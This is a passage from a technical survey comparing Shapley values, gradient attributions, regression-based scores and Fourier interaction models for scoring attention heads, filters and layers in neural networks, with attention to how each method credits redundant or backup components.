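In GPT-2, exact patching has the highest score in the table, and the five-step correction comes close to it. GIM matches the correction, even though its estimates of single-head effects on this task had an error of 54.7%, compared with 3.0% for the correction. A method can therefore find a good circuit without estimating single-ablation effects accurately. In Qwen, exact patching does worse than three of the approximations, and on multiple choice it does no better than EAP. The effect of removing one edge at a time is evidently not the best guide to which edges belong together in that model. The five-step correction is meant to approximate exact patching, so accuracy alone cannot explain its higher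 scores on Qwen, unless the two evaluations differed.

GIM's lead is not clear evidence that it corrects for compensation, either. GIM does about as well as EAP-IG on MIB's second score, which ranks edges by size regardless of sign and measures how closely the circuit matches the full model. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's advantage on the main score may come from separating helpful edges from harmful ones.

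Other recent methods change the path or the propagation rule. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library for finding circuits, EAP-GP replaces the straight path of EAP-IG, which can help where that path crosses saturated regions but takes about twice as much computation. EAP-IG remains the library's recommended default. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) keeps the EAP and EAP-IG formulas but replaces the gradient with relevance propagation, which passes credit backwards by modified rules, and tests the result on the MIB benchmark. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns its scores through training and extends MIB to individual neurons.

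MIB was not designed to reveal redundancy. If either of two edges can support a behaviour, a circuit with only one of them may perform as well as a circuit with both, so a method can do well on the benchmark while giving the other edge no credit.

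## Shapley values for image filters and multilingual attention heads

None of the gradient methods above averages over coalitions directly. Ghorbani and Zou did so for image classifiers in 2020, and William Held and Diyi Yang adapted the method to a multilingual language model in 2022. Both teams wanted to find the components that a network depends on or would be better without, rather than to study redundancy.

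### Sampling orders of filters

Ghorbani and Zou scored the convolutional filters of two networks. Inception-v3, which sorts photographs into ImageNet categories, has 17,216 filters. SqueezeNet, which they trained to classify faces as male or female, has 2,976. They ablated a filter by fixing its output at its mean over validation images. The value of a coalition of filters was the network's accuracy with all other filters ablated, without retraining. For Inception-v3, they measured accuracy on random batches of 128 images.

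Their algorithm treats sampling as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to decide which slot machine to try next. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random order of all the filters and start from the intact network.
2. Ablate the filters one at a time in that order. Each drop in accuracy is one sample of a filter's marginal contribution to the filters still active.
3. When accuracy falls below a threshold, stop running the network and record zero for every filter left in the order.
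4. Update each filter's average and a confidence interval around it.
5. Keep sampling only those filters whose interval still contains the 100th-largest average, and stop when there are none.

On SqueezeNet, the selective sampling in step 5 needed 8.7% as many samples as ordinary sampling, and the two methods' values had a rank correlation of 0.988. Step 3 saved roughly another factor of ten because Inception-v3 stops working once about 10% of its filters are missing at random, and SqueezeNet once about 20% are.

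The algorithm finds the top hundred filters but is not designed to rank the others. The values of all filters in Inception-v3 add up to at most its accuracy of 0.74, which works out to an average of at most about 0.00004 per filter. The algorithm's error tolerance is 0.0001, which is larger than that average.

### A few critical filters

Inception-v3's accuracy depended on very few filters. Ablating the 10 with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy from 74% to 38%, ablating the top 20 reduced it to 8%, and ablating the top 30 reduced it to chance. Ablating 20 random filters did not change accuracy.

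Changing the value function changed which filters ranked highest. In one experiment, Ghorbani and Zou altered images slightly so that Inception-v3 would misclassify them, and set the value to the attack's success rate minus the accuracy on unaltered images. The resulting Shapley values had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with those for ordinary accuracy. Ablating the top 16 filters cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell to 67%. An attacker who knew which filters were missing could still design a new attack.

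For SqueezeNet, they computed each filter's Shapley value for accuracy on a set of faces balanced by gender and race, and looked for filters with negative values. Ablating the most negative ones raised accuracy on this set from 84.9% to 91.7%, and on black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9%.

### Shapley values against neuron conductance

The main rival was neuron conductance, which Kedar Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced in 2018 as an extension of integrated gradients to units inside a network. The input moves from a baseline image ($\alpha=0$) to the actual one ($\alpha=1$), and a unit with activation $a_i$ gets

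$$\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}\,\frac{da_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha,$$

where $F$ is the network's output. The score adds up how much the output changes because of the unit's own changes along the path.

| Test | Neuron Shapley | Neuron conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Filters to remove before ImageNet accuracy falls to chance | 30 | about 60 |
| Accuracy on the class "Carousel" after removing the top 10 | 20% | 64% |
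| Accuracy on "Carousel" after removing the top 20 | 8% | 40% |
| Accuracy on the balanced faces after removing harmful filters | 91.7% | 88.7% (105 filters) |
| Accuracy on unaltered images after stopping the attack | 67% (16 filters) | 53.2% (20 filters) |

The carousel figures come from 25 test images, so 20% and 64% correspond to 5 and 16 images. Both methods also computed their scores from 25 images. The comparison on general accuracy was less even, because the Shapley values were computed from 25,000 images and the conductance scores from 100.

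Ghorbani and Zou report similar running times on 100 machines, 21 hours for Shapley values and 19 for conductance. The times are similar because of their implementation, which computed conductance separately for each filter. One forward and one backward pass give the terms of the conductance formula for every filter at once, so their 100 images and 50 steps would need only about 5,000 such pairs of passes (100 × 50). The Shapley run used about 3,000 random orders, most with fewer than 1,500 ablations, for a total of up to 4.5 million evaluations, each on a batch of 128 images.

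The test also favours Shapley values. It removes many filters at once and measures accuracy, and the Shapley samples likewise measured accuracy in networks that already lacked many filters. Conductance keeps every filter active and attributes the network's output, rather than its accuracy, to the filters.

A comparison with single ablation would be more informative about redundancy, since both scores can use the same value function. Ghorbani and Zou made this comparison for four classes and found that Shapley values identified critical filters more effectively. However, with 25 images, a single-ablation effect can only be a multiple of four percentage points. Most of the 17,216 filters probably tied at zero, so the single-ablation ranking may have failed because the measurement was too coarse.

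### How much credit a replaceable filter gets

The early collapse of these networks also limits how far averaging can correct for redundancy. Let $t$ be the share of filters still active in a random order. Suppose that Inception-v3 works while $t$ is above 0.9 and fails below that, and that a filter nothing can replace adds $c$ to accuracy as long as the network works. Its Shapley value is

$$\int_{0.9}^{1}c\,dt=0.1c.$$

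A filter with one perfect substitute adds $c$ only if the substitute is already gone, which has probability $1-t$. Its value is

$$\int_{0.9}^{1}c\,(1-t)\,dt=0.005c.$$

The replaceable filter therefore gets a twentieth of what the irreplaceable one gets. In the two-component game solved by hand, it would get half. With two perfect substitutes, it gets 1/300. In SqueezeNet, which tolerates the loss of about 20% of its filters, a filter with one substitute gets a tenth of what an irreplaceable one gets.

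These fractions are rough because the performance of real networks declines gradually. Exact Shapley values would also give replaceable filters little credit, because a filter's substitute is seldom missing while the rest of the network still works. Stopping early in step 3 does not cause this low credit, since it only skips contributions that are close to zero.

An experiment with dropout comes closest to testing redundancy in these networks. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second SqueezeNet while randomly disabling each filter half of the time. Its filters had Shapley values closer to zero, and it withstood the removal of almost half of them, starting with the lowest-valued, but removing the 30 highest-valued filters still ruined it. Ghorbani and Zou suggest that dropout makes filters more redundant. They did not ablate pairs or groups of filters to find out which ones replace one another.

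### Heads that lower accuracy in other languages

Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, used the same kind of sampling to look for harmful attention heads in XLM-R Base, a 144-head model pretrained on text in many languages. They fine-tuned it on English examples of a task and tested it in other languages. They suspected that some heads help with particular languages and add noise in the rest.

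Each head has a gate $g_h$ that multiplies its output, so the attention part of a layer becomes

$$\sum_h g_h\,\mathrm{Att}_h(x),\qquad g_h\in\{0,1\}.$$

Closing a gate replaces the head's output with zeros. The value of a coalition is the model's accuracy on 512 examples in the target language, minus its accuracy with every gate closed.

Held and Yang changed the sampling in two ways. They abandoned each random order once fewer than half of the heads remained, and they stopped sampling a head once its confidence interval lay entirely above zero. They then removed every head whose interval lay entirely below zero. Three separate runs selected the same heads.

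The first task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Removing four to nine heads per language raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on average over 15 languages, with the largest gain in Chinese, from 73.5% to 77.2%. The second task was to label parts of speech in 13 languages. Only six of these languages had heads to remove, and their accuracy rose by 3.4 points on average. Chinese again gained the most, rising from 50.2% to 62.6% with 18 heads removed.

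One head in the sixth layer fits the idea of language-specific interference well, because its Shapley value on the sentence-pair task was positive for Swahili and negative for the other 14 languages. But most of the gain on that task did not depend on choosing heads for each language. Removing the four heads with negative values for English raised average accuracy over all 15 languages by the same 1.6 points (calculated from the published results). Those heads evidently hurt most of the languages, including English. On part-of-speech labelling, no head had a negative value for English, so the English values could not identify heads to remove.

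### The gate-gradient score as a rival

Held and Yang compared their method with the score of Michel and colleagues, the size of a head's output times its gradient. In terms of the gates, it is

$$I_h=\mathbb E\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial g_h}\right|\quad\text{at } g_h=1,$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the loss and the average is over examples. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) describes it as the expected first-order increase in loss when the head is masked. But the absolute value removes the difference between an increase and a decrease, so a harmful head can score as high as a useful one.

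For each language, every method had to remove the same number of heads. The next table gives average changes in accuracy, calculated from the published results. The part-of-speech column covers the six languages in which heads were removed.

| Heads chosen by | Sentence pairs | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Negative Shapley value | +1.6 | +3.4 |
| Smallest gate gradient | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| Chance | −3.5 | +0.8 |

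Shapley values did best on average, although the gate gradient matched them on sentence pairs in Hindi and Chinese. The largest gain was 12.4 points in Chinese part-of-speech accuracy, from removing heads chosen by score. Removing 18 random heads raised accuracy by 5.1 points, so part of that gain did not require a score.

The comparison mixes two differences between the methods, because the Shapley value averages over coalitions and was also the only score with a sign. A gradient score can keep its sign too. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) interprets a negative gate gradient as meaning that strengthening the head would lower the loss, and a positive one as meaning that the head may be harmful. Held and Yang tried neither a signed gradient nor single ablation, which also gives a signed score and takes only 144 runs, so it is unclear whether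 finding these harmful heads required an average over coalitions. Computing that average took about 98 times as many arithmetic operations as computing the gradient score.

They also removed heads one at a time until almost none were left, ordering them either by their sampled Shapley values or by the gate gradient. Averaged over the whole sequence, accuracy was 0.6 points higher with the Shapley order. The lead reached 12.2 points with 44% of the model remaining. Past 80% removal, the gradient order did better, but by then neither model was well above chance.

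Ordinary sampling of Shapley values, without early stopping or selective sampling, averaged 1.0 point below the gradient (arithmetic). Noise may explain this, since Held and Yang say that precise estimates made this way would need unreasonable computing time. Early stopping also changes the quantity being estimated. By the calculation used for image filters, a head with one perfect substitute would receive half of an irreplaceable head's credit if all coalitions counted, but only a quarter if the count were limited to coalitions with more than half of the heads. The early-stopping version, which pruned better, may therefore correct less for redundancy.

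*Pruning for Performance* (2025) removed 12 of the 144 heads of a multilingual BERT model because their gradients were zero. This rule would also remove a dormant backup. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) addresses this by recomputing gradient scores after every removal. In the two-component backup game, the backup's gradient rises from 0 to $r$ once the primary is removed, so recomputing would protect the backup.

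### Removing whole layers of language models

Later work on larger language models usually treats layers as the players, so there are only a few dozen. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, scored the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B. Their value function is the intact model's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, divided by the pruned model's, measured on ten passages from books. They ran the model on 8,000 coalitions, trained a small network to predict the values of other coalitions, and averaged each layer's predicted contributions.

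The table gives perplexity on WikiText2, a set of Wikipedia articles, after removing the lowest-scoring layers. According to Ding and colleagues, Shortened-LLaMA scores each layer by how much its removal affects perplexity. SLEB measures the layers again after each removal.

| Layers removed | Shortened-LLaMA | SLEB | Approximate Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.7 | 14.2 | 14.7 |
| 6 | 36.4 | 19.5 | 18.9 |
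| 9 | 82.0 | 27.5 | 24.6 |
| 12 | 304.5 | 58.1 | 38.1 |

The first method chose to remove 12 consecutive layers, 18 through 29, which looks like a case of hidden redundancy. The Shapley-based method spread its removals between layers 8 and 27.

There is some doubt about what the first column measures. Ding and colleagues separately report that deleting layer 27, 10 or 11 individually does the least damage in a model they do not name. Shortened-LLaMA selects neither layer 10 nor layer 11 for any of the four transformers they list. The method also has a gradient-based variant, so the baseline may not be plain single ablation.

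Much of the improvement over the first column comes from re-measuring after each removal, as SLEB does. With three layers removed, SLEB beats the Shapley-based method. With 12 removed from Llama 3 8B, its WikiText2 perplexity is 126.9, against 304.5 for the Shapley-based method, though SLEB is worse on the other two text collections. But re-measuring can miss the best combination. In the unnamed model, deleting layer 27 does the least harm of any single deletion, and layer 10 is the best second deletion, for a perplexity of 15.45. Deleting layers 10 and 11 instead gives 15.43, which is only slightly better.

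Ding and colleagues sampled only coalitions of 18, 21, 24, 27 or 30 layers, so these scores are not strictly Shapley values. When they drew coalitions at random without this restriction, perplexity rose from 24.6 to 60.0 after nine removals and from 38.1 to 115.6 after twelve. For pruning, a layer's contribution in networks of roughly the intended size appears more useful than its average contribution over all sizes. Part of the increase in perplexity may come from the small prediction network, which becomes unreliable on coalitions unlike those it was trained on.

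Few published results compare Shapley values with gradient methods. Ding and colleagues plot one gradient-based baseline, LLM-Pruner, and report that their method has lower perplexity at equal model size. But LLM-Pruner removes heads and neurons within layers, so the two methods differ in both the score they use and the kind of component they remove.

*Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses layer scores to decide what share of the weights to remove from each layer. To score a layer, the method considers only coalitions in which the missing layers all lie in a small window around it, so it cannot detect overlap between distant layers. Varying the share by layer lowered perplexity from 18.42 to 15.10 when SparseGPT, an established pruning method, removed 70% of LLaMA-7B's weights. This shows a benefit over equal shares,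 but other ways of setting unequal shares might do as well, and the paper does not include a gradient attribution baseline.

### A game about attention patterns

Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, removes heads according to the entropy-based game mentioned earlier. The method records which positions each head attends to most on 500 mathematics problems. The value of a set of heads is the joint entropy of these records, which measures how varied they are, not how well the model performs.

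A head's score in this game does not depend on its output. A head whose output weights are all zero cannot affect the model, so every game based on performance would give it a value of zero, but here it gets a positive score if its attention varies between problems. A head that always attends most to the same positions has zero entropy and gets no credit, however important its output may be.

The score also handles redundancy the wrong way round. Let $H_i$ be the entropy of head $i$ and $I_{ij}$ the information that heads $i$ and $j$ share. Cut off at pairs, Bouchaffra's formula is

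$$H_i+\tfrac12\sum_{j\ne i}I_{ij}.$$

But the joint entropy of two heads is $H_i+H_j-I_{ij}$, so the pair's dividend is $-I_{ij}$ and the plus sign should be a minus. In this game, two heads with identical patterns of entropy $H$ have Shapley values of $H/2$ each, but the formula gives each $1.5H$. An unrelated head with the same entropy gets $H$. Pruning by the formula's scores, lowest first, would therefore remove the unrelated head before either copy. Reversing the sign of the whole game would correct the second term but make the first one negative.

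In BERT's first layer, the shared information is about 6.215 for nearly every pair of heads, which Bouchaffra takes as evidence of high redundancy. But 6.215 is also the natural logarithm of 500, the highest value that 500 samples can give. A pair reaches it whenever each head's record is different for every problem, whether the two heads are unrelated or copies of each other.

Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of GPT-2's heads raised perplexity on the mathematics problems from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing the same share at random raised it to about 38.0. At removal rates up to about 12%, random removal sometimes did better. Bouchaffra reports no comparison with single ablation or a gradient score.

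## Scores fitted to random ablations of many components

Ghorbani and Zou averaged each filter's contribution over sampled coalitions of filters. A researcher can also ablate thousands of random sets of components, record the output each time, and fit a simple model that predicts the output from the list of active components. Testing the model on held-out ablations then shows how well the fitted scores predict the effect of removing many components at once.

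### One weight per component

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) introduced a method of this kind, COAR (component attribution via regression), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. For a single input, COAR predicts the value of a coalition as a sum of weights:

$$\hat v(S)=b+\sum_{i\in S}w_i.$$

Shah and colleagues use the set of ablated components, whereas $S$ here is the set left active. They ablate random subsets of a fixed size by setting the components' parameters to zero, then fit $b$ and the weights by least squares, with separate weights for each input. For image classifiers, the value is the logit of the right class minus the highest logit of any wrong class.

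To test the weights, they ablated new random subsets of components and correlated the predicted values with the measured ones. The table gives this correlation, averaged over inputs, for tests that ablated the same share of components as the fit did.

| Network and data | Components | Share ablated | Ablations for the fit | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 images | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 | 0.74 |
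| ResNet-50, ImageNet images | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, short stories | 64,512 | 2.5% | 200,000 | 0.85 |
| Phi-2, yes-or-no questions | 55,552 | 2.5% | 100,000 | 0.66 |

The components are convolutional filters in the two ResNets, single rows of weight matrices in GPT-2, and blocks of ten rows in Phi-2. Shah and colleagues also fitted scores for 82,944 components of a vision transformer, using 200,000 ablations.

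COAR predicted joint ablations better than four other scores on all three image networks: single-ablation effects, a gradient estimate of those effects, and two scores based on integrated gradients, one of which was neuron conductance. On ResNet-50, with 5% of filters ablated, single-ablation effects came second with a correlation of 0.34. They explained about 12% of the variance (the square of the correlation), compared with 42% for COAR. The two scores based on integrated gradients had low correlations on all three networks.

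Extra computation doesn't explain this lead. Single ablation takes 22,720 runs on ResNet-50, and COAR still did better with 20,000, a fifth of its usual number. (With fewer runs than weights, least squares has no unique solution, so that result also depends on how the solver picks one.)

Both methods add up one score per component and differ only in how many other filters are ablated when they measure it. A single ablation leaves all other filters on, while COAR measures each filter with about 1,100 others ablated. The gap between 0.34 and 0.65 is therefore evidence that filters interact, but it does not show how much of the interaction is redundancy.

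### How the ablation rate sets the credit

Suppose the experimenter ablates each component independently with probability $p$. Whether component $i$ is on then gives no information about the others, and with enough runs its least-squares weight is a difference between two averages:

$$w_i=\mathbb E[v\mid i\text{ on}]-\mathbb E[v\mid i\text{ off}]=g_i(1-p).$$

The weight therefore corresponds to a single point on the diagonal of Owen's function, whereas the Shapley value averages over the whole diagonal. At low ablation rates, the weight is close to the effect of ablating the component alone. KernelSHAP instead weights the coalitions so that the coefficients of the linear fit are Shapley values.

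If two components are interchangeable, each adds 1 when the other is off and nothing otherwise. Each component's weight is therefore the ablation rate $p$, or 0.05 at a rate of 5%, although its Shapley value is 0.5. With three copies, a component adds 1 only when both others are off, so its weight is $p^2$.

| Share ablated | Weight of one of two copies | Weight of one of three copies | Variance explained with two copies |
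|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 10% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 18% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 67% |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 95% |

The last column (arithmetic) gives the share of variance in the two-copy game that the best additive model explains at each ablation rate $p$. This share is $2p/(1+p)$, so the fit is worst at the low rates that COAR uses.

Partial backup gives a similar result. If the backup restores 0.7 of the primary's effect, the primary's fitted weight at a 5% ablation rate is $1-0.7\times0.95=0.335$. Its single-ablation effect is 0.3 and its Shapley value is 0.65. The fitted weight is therefore 0.035 above the single-ablation effect, while the Shapley value is 0.35 above it, ten times as much.

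The ablation rate also matters for a component whose effect changes sign, like backup head 11.2 of GPT-2 small in the measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues. If an experimenter switched off the name movers as a group in 5% of runs, a fit would give the head a weight of −0.33. At 50%, the weight would be −0.06.

COAR's subsets all have the same size, so adding the same constant to every weight and adjusting $b$ to compensate does not change any prediction for subsets of that size. The fit therefore determines the differences between weights but not their common level. In networks with thousands of components, these differences are close to those from independent ablations.

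Raising the ablation rate would give redundant components more credit, but it can break the network. Shah and colleagues found that ablating 15% of components significantly reduced the accuracy of the ResNets but not of the vision transformer. They chose rates low enough that the ablated network's outputs were still related to the intact network's.

They also tried halving activations instead of removing them, and on ResNet-18 the correlation stayed above 0.75 for most rates from 1% to 40%. But this milder intervention may hide redundancy. If two components each write 1 and a later step caps their sum at 1, halving both still leaves an output of 1.

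A more promising approach would be to fit the weights at two ablation rates and look for components whose weight grows with the rate. In the two-copy game, each copy's weight doubles when the rate rises from 5% to 10%, while the weight of an irreplaceable component with no interactions stays the same. Shah and colleagues fitted weights for ResNet-50 at both rates and report that each set predicts best near its own rate.

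### Why adding scores cannot predict the loss of a pair

Any additive prediction for two components $a$ and $b$, with the rest of the network held fixed, satisfies

$$\hat v(\{a,b\})+\hat v(\varnothing)=\hat v(\{a\})+\hat v(\{b\}).$$

In the backup game, the true values on the left add up to 1 and those on the right to $1+r$. The errors in the four predictions must account for the difference of $r$, so at least one prediction is wrong by $r/4$ or more. This bound holds for single-ablation effects, gradient scores, Shapley values and COAR weights, whatever constant one adds. A model with one extra term for the pair can fit all four values exactly.

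Shapley values can be especially poor predictors because they are designed to divide a total. With three interchangeable copies, they predict a value of 1/3 when one copy is active, but the true value is 1. If all eight combinations of active and ablated copies are equally likely, their squared error is almost twice that of always predicting the average. The best additive fit explains 43% of the variance.

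Average accuracy on random subsets can conceal this problem, because a random removal of 5% of components includes both members of a given pair in only one run in 400. In GPT-2's name-mover circuit, Gong and colleagues found that the effects of removing the three primary name movers roughly add up, as do the effects of removing random sets of as many heads as the primaries and backups combined. Only removing the primaries and backups together causes a far larger loss than the sum of the separate effects.

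Additive weights can still identify components whose joint removal has a large effect. Shah and colleagues used them to choose eight of ResNet-50's 22,720 filters. Ablating those eight reduced accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% and left overall accuracy intact. Another network had learned from its training images to label anything with a small blue square as an airplane. Ablating 25 selected filters raised its accuracy on images with the square from 37% to 84%. Both searches chose components with distinctive weights, so they could easily have missed the members of a redundant group.

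### Fitting interactions without listing them all

Adding a term for every pair quickly becomes impractical. The 22,720 filters of ResNet-50 form about 258 million pairs, and larger sets are more numerous still. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, assume that only a few interactions matter and search for those. They write the value function as a Fourier series over coalitions:

$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}F(T)\,(-1)^{|S\cap T|}.$$

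Each set $T$ has a coefficient $F(T)$, and the term for $T$ changes sign whenever one member of $T$ switches on or off. For two interchangeable components, the constant is $3/4$, and the coefficient is $-1/4$ for each component and for the pair.

SPEX chooses its ablation patterns so that each measured quantity is a sum of many coefficients. When one coefficient dominates the sum, the way the sum's sign changes as the patterns shift identifies that coefficient's set $T$. SPEX decodes these signs with an error-correcting code, which lets it handle about 1,000 input features without testing every set.

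Kang and colleagues applied SPEX to words and sentences, not to model components. SPEX reproduced the outputs of language models up to 20% more faithfully than methods that assign one score per feature. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) calls SPEX highly transferable but notes that researchers have tested it on only a handful of datasets.

With 100 features, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this number by using a pattern in the coefficients that SPEX had found. When a set of features had one of the largest coefficients, on average more than 80% of the sets formed by leaving out one of its members did too.

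ProxySPEX therefore works in three steps:

1. Run the model on random subsets, with each feature on half the time.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. These are small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it.
3. Compute the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keep the largest, about 200 in the tests on text and images.

An optional regression then refines the remaining coefficients. The method performed as well as SPEX in classifying film reviews and matching images to captions with about a tenth as many model runs, but it was only about three and five times faster overall, respectively. These figures are for input features, and neither paper compares the two methods on attention heads.

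### What redundancy looks like to the trees

This approach suits small redundant groups. Ablating pairs reveals nothing about three interchangeable components, but in the Fourier series each single component, each pair and the triple all have a coefficient of $-1/8$, so the trees can start with single components and build up to the triple.

Larger groups are much harder to detect. When each run ablates a random half of the components, ten interchangeable copies are all off in only one run in 1,024, or about five times in 5,000 runs. Together they may supply 1.0 logit, but they add no more variance to the outputs than a single irreplaceable component worth 0.06 (our calculation). Including them therefore does little to reduce the squared error that the fit minimises.

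Discarding small coefficients can make this worse. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) describes a version of ProxySPEX that keeps the fewest coefficients needed to explain 95% of the squared total. The paper's own method, ProxySHAP, calculates Shapley and Banzhaf interactions from the trees without discarding any coefficients. ProxySHAP should keep more of a large group's credit if the trees have learned that group's interaction, but it cannot recover an interaction the trees missed.

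Once the Fourier coefficients are available, Shapley values need no further runs of the network. Butler and colleagues give the conversion

$$\phi_i=-2\sum_{T\ni i,\;|T|\text{ odd}}\frac{F(T)}{|T|}.$$

For three copies this gives $2(1/8+1/24)=1/3$, the correct value. The conversion is exact for the fitted trees, but its accuracy for the network depends on how well the trees fit.

### An experiment on 96 attention heads

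Butler and colleagues tested interactions between components in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, using 231 multiple-choice questions on American history. They fitted their models on 120 of the questions and tested the pruned networks on the other 111.

The experiment covered three separate groups of 96 heads, in layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32. Each run switched off a random subset of one group's heads and recorded accuracy. There were 5,000 runs per group, and each run took about 1.7 seconds on an H100 processor, so a group took about two and a half hours.

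The additive method in the comparison was LASSO, a linear regression with a penalty that pushes small weights to zero. Both methods used the same 5,000 runs to choose which heads to keep. A third method tried 5,000 random subsets of the required size and chose the one with the highest accuracy on the questions used for fitting.

At all three pruning levels, networks pruned using ProxySPEX had higher test accuracy than those pruned using either rival method. Interactions within a layer accounted for more of the fitted variation in later layers than in earlier ones. These results are direct evidence that interaction terms can help select heads, but they have two limitations as evidence about redundancy.

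Butler and colleagues report the accuracy of the selected networks, but not how closely either fit predicts new ablations of heads. A better selection could come from finding heads that depend on each other or pairs that do harm together, as well as heads that can substitute for each other. They also do not compare the selections with those based on single-ablation or gradient scores.

The second concerns the ablation itself. After setting heads to zero, Butler and colleagues multiplied each layer's remaining attention output by the ratio of total heads to heads still on. If a layer has two heads that each add 1 to a logit, turning one off doubles the other's contribution, so the total stays at 2 until both are off. The heads look interchangeable, although ordinary ablation would show two independent effects.

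Some of the interactions within layers may therefore come from this rescaling, which would favour ProxySPEX over the additive fit. The effect should be weaker with 32 heads per layer than with two. The rescaling alone cannot explain why interactions are stronger in later layers, since it was the same for all three groups. Repeating the comparison without rescaling would show how much of ProxySPEX's advantage remains.

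### When the extra terms improve prediction

*Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) proposes a more direct test, treating ablations, gradients and second derivatives as different ways to measure component effects. The procedure starts with an additive model, which takes little compute to fit, and checks it on interventions left out of the fit. It adds interaction terms only if a simple correction leaves errors that those terms reliably reduce.

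On GPT-2 small's indirect-object task, the additive model was not enough. Erramilli tested interactions between three pairs of head groups, and the interaction between the name movers and the negative name movers improved predictions on new interventions the most. This fits the earlier finding that negative name mover 10.7 changes from harmful to helpful when the name movers are removed, a change that one fixed score cannot represent.

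On Qwen 2.5 7B, by contrast, an additive model of how interventions changed refusal behaviour explained 98.3% of the variance on new interventions after calibration. Adding pairwise terms did not detectably reduce the average error. The need for interaction terms thus varies with the behaviour, as the overlap between sycophancy heads does in *Gotta Catch them all*.

Calibration can sometimes improve gradient scores without adding interactions. In another of Erramilli's tests, multiplying all attribution-patching scores by one fitted number raised the variance explained from 82% to 96%, close to the 97% from an additive model fitted to interventions. This works when the scores are all wrong by a similar factor, but it can't correct the score of a dormant backup, which stays at zero because its gradient is zero.

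For components that replace one another, a correctly fitted interaction model must therefore predict joint ablation better than any sum of individual scores. Evidence that researchers can fit such models in large networks is still limited, because Erramilli's result comes from one circuit in a small model and the Llama experiment measured pruning. Fitting also requires runs in which the substitutes are ablated together. For a group of four, that happens in one run in 16 if each component is ablated half the time, but in only one in 160,000 if each is ablated 5% of the time.

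## What exact and sampled Shapley values cost in large networks

Shapley values average over every coalition, including those in which all members of a redundant group are off together. But each additional component doubles the number of coalitions, so exact calculation is practical only in small games.

*Circuit Fingerprints* computes Shapley values for one of the smallest games, in which the three players are the query, key and value of a single attention head. Each carries activations from either the original prompt or a contrasting one, which makes $2^3=8$ coalitions. A coalition's score is how strongly the head's output points towards the right answer and away from the wrong one, so only the head has to be rerun. Name-mover heads got most of their credit through the query, and S-inhibition heads through the key. Because the game covers only one head, it cannot show whether another head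 could take over that head's function.

Computing exact Shapley values for attention heads requires running the model once for every coalition of heads. Gong and colleagues report 5.7 seconds on one GPU for about 290 runs of GPT-2 small, each over 48 prompts, or about 0.02 seconds per run. For Llama 3.1 8B, they report 360 seconds for about 2,050 runs, or about 0.18 seconds per run. The times below for full enumeration are calculated from these speeds.

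| Players | Coalitions | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Ten heads of GPT-2 small | 1,024 | 20 seconds |
| The 12 heads of one GPT-2 small layer | 4,096 | 80 seconds |
| 26 heads of GPT-2 small | 67 million | 15 days |
| All 144 heads of GPT-2 small | $2\times10^{43}$ | $10^{34}$ years |
| All 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B | $2\times10^{308}$ | $10^{300}$ years |

*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* cuts the Shapley formula off at pairs, and gives the 4,096 subsets of one layer as an example of why. If the value function is based on the model's performance, 4,096 runs are feasible, so the cut-off is unnecessary at that size.

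Enumerating every coalition gives exact Shapley values only if each coalition's value is exact. When ablated outputs come from random draws, every $v(S)$ is an average over those draws. Aghilar and colleagues give a formula for the number of draws that keeps all these averages within a chosen error at once. For 1,024 coalitions, a loss between 0 and 1, an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, it gives about 2,100 draws per coalition, or 2.2 million runs (arithmetic). Replacing a head's output with a fixed average avoids these repeated draws.

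### Shortcuts and hardness proofs

Some games have a shortcut for computing exact Shapley values. In *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013) cite Deng and Papadimitriou's work on induced subgraph games, where a coalition's value is the total weight of the links between its members. In these games, a player's Shapley value is half the total weight of its own links.

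A similar shortcut works for components if no interaction involves more than two of them. All the Shapley values can then be calculated from the effects of ablating each head and each pair of heads. This takes 10,440 runs for 144 heads and 524,800 for 1,024. The shortcut fails for redundant groups of three or more heads, because ablating pairs can miss them.

Maleki and colleagues list weighted voting games among those for which computing exact Shapley values is intractable. In such a game, a coalition wins if its members' weights add up to at least a quota. Heads can form a weighted voting game even when they do not repair each other. Suppose each head adds a fixed amount to the logit difference, and the value is 1 if the right answer has the higher logit and 0 otherwise. These amounts are the weights, and finding the heads' exact Shapley values is hard in general. If the value is the logit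 difference itself, each head's Shapley value is the amount it adds.

Most hardness proofs concern SHAP, the usual name for Shapley values of a model's input features. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that computing these values exactly is #P-hard even for logistic regression when missing features take random values. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a puzzle when each one is easy to check. A neuron with a sigmoid activation is a logistic regression, so the result also covers networks of such neurons.

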